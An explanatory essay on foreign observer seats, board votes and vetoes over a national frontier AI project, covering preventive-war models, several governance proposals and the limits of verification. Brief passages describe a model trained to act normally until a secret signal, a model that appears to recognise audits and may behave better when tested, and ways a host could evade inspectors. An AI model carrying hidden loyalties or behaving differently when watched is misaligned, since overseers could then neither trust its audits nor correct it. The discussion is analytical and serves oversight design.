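# Foreign observers, board seats and vetoes on a national frontier AI project

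## Why a leading state might give other governments a seat

A state that leads the world in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, could let other governments observe its project, sit on its board, or veto certain decisions. This is one of several ideas for keeping the peace while one country pulls ahead. It is usually meant to give other states a better reason than the leader's word to believe that the leader will not use its advantage against them.

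A national project is a frontier AI effort that one state runs itself or directs through companies on its soil. The host state is the state whose territory, law and security services the project is under. A foreign seat is any formal place in the project for another government. An observer may see or hear specified things but has no vote. A Japanese observer, for example, might sit in on safety reviews and read the test results for each new model, but could only report back to Tokyo. A voting member can be outvoted, as when a Dutch director on a board of nine opposes releasing a model and loses eight to one. A veto is the power to stop a decision, alone or together with a stated number of others. If the founding agreement requires British consent before anyone copies the model weights to another country, Britain can block the transfer by refusing. The weights are the numbers that make up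 a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. Decisions that the agreement exempts from ordinary majority rule in this way are called reserved matters. One seat can combine these powers, such as an ordinary vote on the budget and a veto on release.

These examples are all invented. As of December 2026 no foreign government has such a seat on an American project, and the United States has no single national project. Companies build American frontier AI, under growing direction from Washington. In July 2026 Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relayed a CNBC report that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies had previously decided this themselves. The White House calls participation voluntary. In September technology executives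 signed a voluntary accord with President Trump and agreed to work with independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also spoke of a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members. Six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The closest thing to a foreign role is the British AI Security Institute's voluntary testing of American models.

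Company boards and the White House both hold power over American AI, so a foreign representative with a seat at only one would miss decisions made at the other.

### A promise that falls due too late

Most promises between states hold because breaking them has consequences. A government that breaks a trade agreement, for example, expects its partners to retaliate. But a state on the way to overwhelming power that promises restraint only has to keep its promise once it has that power, when nobody may be able to punish a breach. Other governments can foresee this, and if they are frightened enough, they have a reason to attack while they still can. Scholars of international relations call this preventive war, and many of them think it happens because the rising state cannot make its side of a settlement believable, even though both sides might prefer to settle.

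Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the problem to American AI. They focus on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. They call the use of such a lead to undermine another country's survival "trampling". They think it far from clear that AI could produce a decisive advantage, but the fear of one is enough to do harm, because a government that expects to lose its sovereignty may accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

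An American promise is hard to believe, on their account, for two reasons. The first is the power shift. Penalties that look heavy today may matter very little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Such a country would have less need of foreign goodwill, and it is doubtful that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so benefited the United States. The second is the type shift, where "type" is the game theory term for what a player really wants. Administrations and the people in them change. No official has ever held power on this scale, so even an official's long record of moderation is weak evidence of how they would use it.

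### How much a breach has to cost

Patell and Guest model the problem as a short game. State A is set to acquire the advantage, and State B fears A but does not know whether it is restrained or aggressive. A first arranges a penalty, *m*, that it will incur only if it breaks its promise not to use the advantage. B then decides whether to attack, and in a war each side loses *c*. If B does not attack, A gets the advantage and chooses whether to use it. If an aggressive A uses it, A gains V_D, the value of domination, minus *m*, and B loses V_B, which is larger than *c*. If A keeps its promise, both sides score zero.

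An aggressive A therefore keeps its promise only if V_D − *m* is no greater than zero, or in the form the authors give it:

V_D ≤ *m*

The penalty for breaking the promise has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, an aggressive A would gain 40 from domination, and B would lose 50 by it. With a penalty of 15, an aggressive A still gains 25 by breaking its promise. B learns nothing from A's willingness to accept the penalty, since A would accept it to avoid being attacked whether or not it was aggressive. B therefore has to rely on its own estimate. It loses 10 if it fights, and 50 if it waits and A turns out to be aggressive, so it will wait only if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is one in five or less. With a penalty of 45, an aggressive A would lose 5 by breaking its promise, so it keeps it, and B can stand down without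 knowing whether A is aggressive.

A leading state cannot show that it is restrained by accepting a burden that stays the same whatever it does later. An aggressive state has more to gain from a few quiet years, so it would accept the burden at least as readily. This is a problem for observer seats, the weakest kind of foreign seat, because an aggressive host could tolerate a foreign observer in the building until it had secured its advantage. To be more than a nuisance, a seat must either make a breach worse for the host or change the other side's estimate of the danger.

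Reassuring a rival is more feasible than it sounds. Patell and Guest stress that real governments are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one to dominate them. A rival that gives even odds at each of these steps puts the overall danger at one in eight, which in the example is already low enough to make waiting the better choice. Reassurance then only has to keep that estimate from rising, and it may not have to do so forever if the rival expects to catch up.

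In the game, *p* is the probability of a type shift, in which a restrained A becomes aggressive before the advantage arrives. Patell and Guest find that B will wait only if *p* is no more than *c* divided by V_B, which is again one in five with the same numbers. Their derivation assumes that a government that has turned aggressive will exploit its lead. But if the penalty exceeds V_D, it won't, and the shift does no damage. The shift is dangerous when the later government values domination more highly than the people who set the penalty had allowed for. So *m* has to be large enough to deter whichever government would value domination most, among those that might plausibly be in office when the advantage arrives. That is much harder to arrange than a penalty that would deter the government now making the promise.

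The institutional measures that Patell and Guest propose are all domestic, and none gives a foreign official a seat. The United States could appoint people with a record of restraint. It could write rules for how the government uses AI, with a public process for changing the model specification, the document in which a developer states how its AI should behave. It could also open Special Access Programs, the Pentagon's arrangements for its most secret weapons, to more members of Congress, and give Congress more control over decisions to use force.

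The closest they come to proposing a foreign hold on the project is an idea they label speculative. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the country could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. The chips would be a physical form of *m*. They acknowledge that a stake that is large by today's standards might be trivial to a country with powerful AI, and that such a country might take its chips back by force. They leave for later research the question of whether several states acting together could build something stronger, which would include a foreign seat.

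### Voice as the price of leadership

An older argument for sharing control starts from the leader's interests. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what winning states did after the great wars. Victory brings a windfall of power, which the winner can use to dominate other states or to try to build a lasting order that they accept. It can also abandon them. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so to win them over the leader has to limit itself in ways they can see. On Ikenberry's reading, the United States did this after 1945 through NATO, the United Nations and the Bretton Woods economic institutions. Its open political system also gave other governments "voice opportunities", chances to learn what American officials were planning and to argue with them. In return, the United States got an order that its followers had little wish to overturn.

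The phrase is also central to Grieco's (1996) study of European monetary union, *State interests and institutional rule trajectories*. Before the union, the German central bank dominated monetary policy for its neighbours, who had little say in it. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2007), in *Uneven Power and the Pursuit of Peace*, Grieco claims that weaker states seek institutional ties with a stronger partner to influence its policies and escape subordination. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni agrees but thinks this doesn't explain why the stronger state would give them a voice.

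Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's own answer is that a rising state may give up some future influence to avoid a preventive war. Suppose the rising state would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and an 80 per cent chance in ten years, and that each side loses a tenth of the disputed stakes by fighting. Its neighbour can expect half the stakes from a war now (a 60 per cent chance of winning, minus the tenth lost in fighting) but only a tenth from a war later. The neighbour will therefore fight now unless it is guaranteed about half permanently. An institution could provide that guarantee by setting each state's votes according to today's balance of power and requiring unanimity to change the rules. Strong states have accepted similar bargains. Prussia had half the population of the nineteenth-century German customs union but a quarter of the votes in its legislature, and Holland had more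 than half the people of the United Dutch Provinces but a single vote in the central assembly.

This version fits AI better than Ikenberry's does, since it concerns a state that has not yet won. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni holds that votes, reputation and the threat of sanctions will not keep a would-be hegemon inside an institution when it believes it could rule without one. Something has to make leaving impractical or impose a serious loss, such as pooled armed forces or valuable assets that a departing member would forfeit. Without something of that kind, a seat on an AI board would give other governments a vote but no way to keep the leading state from leaving.

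The main doubt about this argument is that institutions may bind a leader only while it needs partners. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but was sceptical that "binding institutions" effectively limit a hegemon's power. Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, distinguishes the short run from the long run. Alliances and trade bodies are hard to build, so in the short run a member cannot replace them and must either keep the rules or break them. Over a longer period, a sufficiently powerful state may be able to rewrite the rules. Ikenberry would reply that a wide gap in power makes such bargains easier, because the leader can give up immediate gains for lasting ones and weaker states are keener to have its promises. But that reply depends on the leader caring about a future in which its advantage has shrunk. A state that expected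 AI to keep it ahead permanently would have no decline to insure against. So if the bargain can be made at all, it is probably while the leader still has something to fear or gain from the others.

### Reassuring other states, or guarding against a faction

Proposals for foreign seats often mix two purposes. The first, discussed so far, is to reassure other states about what the host will do to them. The second is to stop a faction inside the host state, such as a president's circle, a group of officers or the heads of a company, from using the project to seize power at home. That would primarily endanger the host's own citizens, and a foreign official is useful because the faction cannot dismiss or promote that person.

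Reassuring other states and guarding against a faction's seizure of power call for different seats. A seat meant to reassure has to go to a government that is afraid, since a Canadian observer would do little to calm Beijing. A friendly government can fill a seat meant to guard against a faction. An observer meant to reassure other states needs to know about weapons and military plans, including lawful ones, because a president with the full support of Congress could still use them against a foreign country. Someone watching for a seizure of power needs to know who instructs the AI systems and whether anyone has secretly altered them. The host gives up some freedom of action to reassure others, but guarding against a faction protects its own constitution, so its legislature might want an observer whatever other governments thought.

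Patell and Guest discuss only reassurance, although the stronger congressional oversight they suggest would also help against a faction. The two purposes overlap in the case of a type shift, because a seizure of power is an extreme type shift in which people who never agreed to the promise replace the government that made it. The purposes can also conflict. A foreign government with a veto over the project could use it to influence the host's domestic struggles, and it may decide that the faction would suit it better than constitutional government.

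## Who has proposed foreign seats, and in what form

The most detailed plan for foreign seats, which includes a draft treaty, is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). In it, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States and eight allies found an organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who do it now, which is stricter than some authors' definitions. His model is Intelsat, the consortium through which governments jointly owned a satellite network. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) favours leaving the work to a company and letting foreign governments buy its shares. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership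 between the US government, its allies and the big technology companies, in which the US government keeps control of decisions. Since May 2026, OpenAI has argued for an American-led body, possibly including China, to govern AI.

None of these proposals comes from a government, and MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong. But these authors try to explain who would get in, what they would learn, what they could decide and why the United States would tolerate them, as anyone who wants foreign seats must.

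### Who gets in

MacAskill's founding group starts with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because they already share secrets. He adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because the chip industry depends on them. It also depends on Taiwan, but he leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join. He also leaves out China, because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Both could join later, as could the European Union and any other government that bought equity and accepted the rules. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. A government would need to provide more than 1 per cent of the investment to get a seat on the board of governors. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and at that price a seat would cost over $10 billion.

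Belfield's allies are mostly the same countries plus Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC is one of the main reasons for wanting allies. Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage too high. Bostrom would let almost anyone buy shares, including individuals, pension funds and governments around the world. He would encourage even strategic rivals to buy them, perhaps with a ceiling of 20 per cent for any one country.

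OpenAI has proposed a US-led international AI body in several forms. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described one that could include China and might grow out of links between the Commerce Department's AI centre and other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July the chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum of government representatives, independent experts and others that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). OpenAI made a further call in September, in the week of the UN General Assembly, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. By then the company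 wanted global AI standards to cover self-improving AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*.

### What a member could see and decide

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes on MacAskill's board, enough to win any ordinary vote, but major decisions would also need the support of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company does the work, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and what limits to put on the model specification, one of which should stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. MacAskill's draft treaty gives governors no stated right to inspect a data centre or read safety test results, so a Dutch governor might have to vote on deploying a model knowing only what the project's managers chose to report.

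In Bostrom's proposal, foreign governments would vote as shareholders, with voting power that depended on their class of shares. In his illustration, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand, but every share receives an equal part of the profits. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to key parties as founder shares. Suppose the company issued 899,000 A shares, 100,000 B shares and 1,000 C shares. A country that bought 200,000 A shares would receive 20 per cent of the profits but only about 7 per cent of the votes. The holders of the C shares would have over a third of the votes and 0.1 per cent of the profits.

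Shareholders also have to obey the host's laws, so Washington could still ban a product, halt development or insist on vetting staff. Bostrom suggests that if the technology moves too fast for ordinary regulation, government representatives might work inside the company, but he means the host's government. Foreign shareholders might learn little. He notes that the authorities can restrict the voting rights and access to information of foreigners who invest in American defence companies.

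Belfield considers several voting systems for the allies, including unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. All of them risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so Belfield expects that Washington would decide and the allies would be observers with a right to be consulted. This plan is the most specific about what allies would know. A joint project would have to tell its partners when a training run would happen, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. It might also produce risk assessments before training and test results before deployment.

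Under Belfield's proposal, allied countries might also get access to the model. They could use it over the internet, or licensed bodies in their countries could hold the weights under monitoring. A country with the weights and enough chips could keep running the model after a dispute with the United States, although it could not count on getting the next model. It may still value this more than a right to be consulted.

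Members of OpenAI's forum would set standards and receive expert analysis of what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. The forum would not put a foreign official inside any project. Altman and Lehane both compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which polices civilian nuclear energy. But as SiliconANGLE points out, checking what happens inside a data centre is far harder than inspecting an enrichment plant, and it is still unclear how anyone would enforce the standards.

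### If the host takes the company

Bostrom worries a good deal about expropriation. An AGI company might make enormous profits and become central to national security while employing few people, and voters might blame it for mass unemployment. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across politically important districts, but this would be harder for an AGI company, which would have few jobs to offer. In the full version of his scheme, the US government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could keep data centres and intellectual property abroad, and foreign governments might hold keys that, used together, could shut down its American hardware. He also counts on the company having influential owners in many countries, including the United States, who would have a personal reason to defend its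 property rights.

This works best against seizure of the whole company. American investors would have less reason to resist a law that forced only foreigners to sell, since they could buy the shares cheaply. The host can also cut off foreigners' access to the product without touching their shares. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to withdraw them for a time, according to SiliconANGLE. A foreign shareholder in Bostrom's company could likewise keep every share but lose the use of its AI. Bostrom recognizes this problem and accepts that rivals may keep building their own AI even if they own a large stake and trust Washington to respect it.

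### Why the United States would agree

MacAskill and Belfield both begin with the money and chips that allies could contribute. Allies could share the cost, which Belfield thought in 2024 could reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more. They also have Dutch machines for printing the finest circuits, chip factories in Taiwan, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Scandinavia, all of which the project needs. MacAskill adds that a treaty could give the United States priority for chips, or even reserve the most advanced ones for the project. He also thinks it would help with recruitment, because some of the best people, including Americans, might be reluctant to work for a project that left one government in control.

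Bostrom doubts the cost argument for a joint project. He argues that private investors can pay for AGI, while many governments would struggle to fund their share. If so, the allies matter mainly as suppliers. His own scheme would appeal to Washington because the country where the company is incorporated would normally collect most of the tax on its profits.

MacAskill also lists possible threats. Allies could refuse to supply chips and chipmaking machines, or supply China instead. They could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build a competitor, an "Airbus for AGI". Some states might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. He wants a group of democracies to form a coalition before approaching Washington, so that they can bargain together. He admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but he thinks governments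 would act very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that they could lose all their power by missing out on it. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the coalition would be asking for so little.

Belfield is more cautious about a project without the United States. Such a project could combine European money, Asian chips and Canadian energy, and the possibility gives allies some leverage. But East Asian allies rely on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts that they could defend themselves alone or that Britain and France could protect them instead.

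As MacAskill points out, the United States is more likely to sign an agreement that asks little of it, but such an agreement is also worth less to everyone else. He also thinks US leaders are more likely to accept a joint project if they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, although he doubts they will expect one. But leaders who do expect one also have the most to gain from keeping AGI to themselves.

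OpenAI presents its proposed forum as a way for Washington to use its lead. Lehane told reporters that the lead gives the United States an opportunity to build something global, though White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the forum, since it sells the kind of technology that members would get.

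### Calls for oversight without a seat

Other authors want foreign oversight but say little about its form. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about small groups that might use AI to seize power. If a country centralises AI development in a single project, the paper recommends that legislative committees, courts and "ideally" allied nations oversee it. It also recommends sharing information with allied countries where possible, but treats sharing as essential only for the project's staff, the host country's officials and legislators, and expert bodies. Countries could share decisions through agreements like the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact between Britain and the United States on the atomic bomb. But the paper singles out a domestic measure as especially promising: contracts between AI companies and their own government that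 let either side veto particularly dangerous work.

The researcher Carl Shulman told the podcast 80,000 Hours that legal and political authority over AI should reflect "multiple political factions, multiple countries", so that one faction in one country cannot force the rest of the world to follow it. He also wants assurance that an AI that several states build together will not betray the group for one member. He considered this very difficult with the techniques available at the time, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal. A foreign official could attend every meeting of such a project without learning that the signal exists.

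In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a much stronger board for an American government project and looks to American institutions for its members. Congress would give the board binding authority, and appointments could work as they do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them. The members would be technical experts with the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model at a new scale or to use it for certain kinds of research, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree before the project passed each checkpoint.

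The allies in Belfield's proposal would have nothing like these powers. But a Japanese expert on Hastings-Woodhouse's board would do little to reassure the Japanese government about American intentions, because the board would, as far as possible, rule only on technical safety. US policymakers would still decide how to use AI for strategic purposes.

### The countries left outside

MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. He calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to keep one country from making all the decisions. He thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but that it would be harder to bring about, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

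He does offer benefits to non-member countries "in good standing", meaning those that stop training frontier models and do not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted use of the project's AI over the internet, trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share a tenth of the equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, each would get just under 0.03 per cent of the equity from the equal half, and India might get nearly 1 per cent from the population half. Non-members that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

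A country outside the club has no vote, and it must also give up frontier AI or be shut out of the trade. The promise about sovereignty is weak because the members decide whether the country is in good standing. If they wanted to break the promise, they could first vote that the country no longer qualified.

Bostrom answers the complaint that poor people can buy few shares by comparing open investment with a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He measures the inequality of each option with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing share ownership. On these figures open investment is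 only slightly fairer, and they measure ownership better than control, which could be far more unequal with some shares carrying a thousand votes each.

Belfield sees a moral case for sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries but observes that many international agreements look more like deals. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, these countries can offer access to genetic resources in return for a share of the resulting benefits. Belfield leaves open what they could offer in a deal over AI.

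Governments outside an American-led group have other AI forums available to them. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), in the summer of 2026 the G7 invited the heads of frontier AI companies to join its leaders at their summit in France, while the United Nations convened all 193 of its members for a first dialogue on AI governance. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Membership may make an American offer of restricted access less tempting, though it is not the same as a seat on a Chinese AI project.

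### Legitimacy without limits

A foreign seat could make American domination look respectable without restraining it. With allies on the board, an American decision looks like a joint one, and a government that might have objected is already associated with it. Belfield lists among the benefits to the United States that an adversary may find it harder to present a joint project as illegitimate. MacAskill promotes his plan to Americans by saying it would entrench their dominance through a monopoly they largely control. Critics of foreign seats could cite both passages in support of their case.

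Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most of its partners more or less content, because they could withdraw, and that it would be hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack in secret. MacAskill expects partners to insist on checks and balances because each fears being dominated by the others, and under his proposal, major decisions need more than American votes. Both also argue that a project the United States ran alone would leave other countries with even less influence.

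But withdrawal only hurts the United States if the partner can take its contribution away. The Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines, whereas a country that had contributed money and scientists might get neither back. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the wartime bomb project, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

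MacAskill's plan would limit the United States more than Belfield's, at least on paper. But his list of major decisions covers when to deploy a model, not what a member's army does with it afterwards. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. The treaty is also interim. Its members would settle the permanent terms by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first, and the balance of power might have shifted by then.

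| Proposal | Who sits | What they see | What they decide | Why the host would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Nine founding states; others can buy in | No stated right to inspect | Major decisions, jointly with the United States | Chips, talent, shared costs; threats from allies |
| Bostrom | Any government that buys shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country | What shareholders see, less any security restrictions | Company votes, weighted by share class and subject to the host's law | Private funding, tax revenue, less hostile rivals |
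| Belfield | US allies and companies | Plans for training runs, risk assessments, test results | Nothing; they are consulted and can leave | Chips, talent, energy, shared costs; a more peaceful signal to rivals |
| OpenAI, as reported by Claims Journal and SiliconANGLE | Governments, possibly including China, and independent experts | Expert analysis of capabilities and risks | Standards for AI companies | A chance to use the American lead to shape global rules |
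| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Ideally allied nations, alongside domestic overseers | Information about the project, where possible | Left open; the Quebec Agreement is one model | Protection against a coup |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Experts from American institutions | The same as contractors on site | Whether to train and use new models | A safer national project |

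## What an observer can learn, and the British case

An observer who only receives reports, like the allies in Belfield's proposal, would know far less than one who can enter the data centre and question staff, like the board members in Hastings-Woodhouse's. A government that doubts the host's promises wants to know how capable the newest model is, what its developers trained it to do, who in the host state is using it, and for what. No single kind of access covers all of this, and a host will be most reluctant to grant the more revealing kinds.

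### What each level of access reveals

At a minimum, a host can let observers read the papers and minutes of the project's board. A Dutch observer who read them would know how much the project was spending, when managers planned to start the next training run, and which members had objected to a release. The papers also record what managers told the board. If managers write that no military agency uses the model, anyone who knows this is false can leak the document. But managers decide what goes into the papers, so the observer would get the managers' own summary of the model's abilities and would learn nothing about uses that the board never discussed.

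Test results from the developer give a better idea of how capable the model is, though the developer still chooses which tests to run and how much of the results to share. Companies publish many such results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) criticises the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. During automated audits, Anthropic had looked inside the model for signs that it thought it was being tested and that this affected its behaviour. It found such signs in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audits make it look safer than it is. An observer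 with only the card could see this problem but could not tell how large it was.

If observers can query the model themselves before its release, they can choose their own tests. They can keep their questions secret, so that nobody can train the model to pass, and repeat a question a thousand times to catch rare behaviour. How much they learn depends on which version they get. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. An observer who could query only Fable might badly underestimate what the approved organisations can do with Mythos.

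Even with the safeguards off, querying shows only the minimum a model can do, because a more skilful team might get it to break into a network when the testers could not. Querying is also a poor way to find out what developers trained the model to do, because it may never trigger a hidden loyalty of the kind Shulman described. Nor can testers learn from the model's answers who else is using it.

Observers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to see which abilities the safeguards were hiding, and examine its inner workings for signs of deception. From the training records, they can learn which data the developers used and which behaviour they rewarded. They might find examples that taught the model to obey one particular official, even if no test had triggered that behaviour. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues,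 2024) includes audits of documents and training transcripts among the methods for inspecting a developer, along with interviews and possibly code reviews.

However, the people under suspicion keep these records and may have left some out. No one can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights. Giving observers access to the weights is also the host's biggest risk, since they could copy the model. A host that fears spying would probably insist that observers examine the weights on its premises.

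Staff who work permanently at the data centres have the best chance of finding out who uses the model and for what. They would notice a new building, an unexplained rise in power use, or a row of machines they were not allowed to approach. But a machine training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Wasil and colleagues think data centre inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips logged their own activity. Resident observers would also need the usage logs because the users are elsewhere, and an official in Washington can give instructions to a model in Texas. A log might show that a defence agency used a third of the computing power in May, but not what the agency used it for, especially if the host had classified the agency's questions.

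Training records and usage logs matter most to an ally guarding against a faction inside the host state. A rival that fears the host itself has a further problem because, as Patell and Guest point out, powerful AI could help invent other technologies that the United States could then use against its adversaries without the AI. Observers at the data centre may see nothing alarming when a model designs a new weapon, or when a factory builds it months later.

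### What observers cannot rule out

Suppose Japanese observers spend a year with a model, its weights and its training records, and find nothing wrong. They can tell their government that this model was harmless when they examined it. To feel safe, the government must also believe that the United States has no equally powerful model that the observers haven't seen. Patell and Guest treat these as separate claims and consider both difficult to verify. Observers can help less with the second, because they can confirm that a project exists by visiting it, but to show that no other project exists they would have to look everywhere one could be.

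Other governments can observe some of this without the host's permission. Wasil and colleagues describe satellites that detect a data centre's heat, customs and bank records that reveal large purchases of chips, and insiders who report what they know. Analysts who can measure the electricity reaching a site can roughly estimate how much computing it does. But a determined host could build underground and pump the heat into a lake, or put the data centre inside a power plant. It could also buy the chips through shell companies, spread them over several smaller sites, and keep the staff so small that few people could inform on the project.

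A second project might not need a secret building. The United States has many large data centres that openly do AI work, and the project could use part of one under an ordinary customer's name. Satellites and power readings would then show nothing unusual. An observer would have little chance of noticing the project without records of what the chips were doing in every large data centre in the country.

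The host could also change a model after the observers had tested it. In the later stages of training, developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can undo this cheaply, as Patell and Guest note. The host could show observers a model that refuses to plan cyberattacks and, by the following week, have a version that agrees to. Observers could compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with later copies. But this would only detect changes in the copies they get to check. The host could also change the model's instructions or remove the filters around it without altering the weights.

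A model that passed every test might also help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider a safeguard in which each model would help build the next only if the next carried the same guarantees. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve. They also think it would be risky, because people might need to change an AI's goals to correct a mistake.

Permanent access is more useful for detecting later changes than for finding a hidden project. Resident observers can repeat their tests every week and ask why the results have changed, but they learn little about a site they don't know exists, however long they stay.

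### How likely detection has to be

Patell and Guest's condition, that the penalty *m* must at least match the value of domination V_D, assumes that a breach always brings the penalty. The following illustration drops that assumption, and is not part of their model. Suppose that other states detect a breach with probability *q* and can impose the penalty only if they detect it. An aggressive state that breaks its promise then gains V_D and expects to lose *q* × *m*, so it keeps the promise only if

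*q* × *m* ≥ V_D

With the earlier figures of 40 for domination and 45 for the penalty, *q* must be at least 40/45, or about 89 per cent. If observers detect 80 per cent of breaches, the expected penalty is 36, and an aggressive state makes a net gain of 4 by breaking its word.

Several weak detection methods can make up for one another, which Wasil and colleagues compare to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. If each method had a 40 per cent chance of catching a breach and failed independently of the others, three together would catch 78 per cent of breaches, and it would take five to pass 89 per cent. In practice the failures would be linked, because a host that planned a secret project would try to defeat all the methods at once.

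The timing of discovery also matters. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Suppose observers would eventually discover 90 per cent of breaches, but a third of those only after the host had become too strong to punish. Then *q* is effectively 60 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 27, and the penalty itself would have to rise to about 67 to keep an aggressive host to its promise.

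If a breach is detected very early, other states may be able to stop it as well as punish it. If they can stop it, the host gets the 40 only if nobody notices, and it keeps its promise if *q* × *m* is at least (1 − *q*) × V_D. With a penalty of 45, a *q* of about 47 per cent is enough. A mediocre observer who reports every week could therefore be more useful than an excellent one who reports once a year.

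A host cannot always make up for poor observers by accepting a huge penalty, because observers can also raise false alarms. If they would detect only one breach in ten, a penalty of 400 would satisfy the condition. But with a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest host would expect to lose 12 by accepting that penalty, more than the 10 it would lose in a war. Patell and Guest see a similar difficulty with automatic punishments, because the larger the penalty, the more certain the restrained state would want to be that an adversary could not fake the evidence.

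### What the British institute tests

Britain's AI Security Institute offers some evidence of what a foreign government can learn. It is part of a government department and has tested frontier models since 2023. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, says in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it has more than 100 technical specialists, who test what the most advanced systems can do, what risks they pose and how well their safeguards work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and report that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies.

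The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on developers' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. It also cannot stop a release. In the terms used for foreign seats, it is an invited observer of several American companies, with no formal place in any of them.

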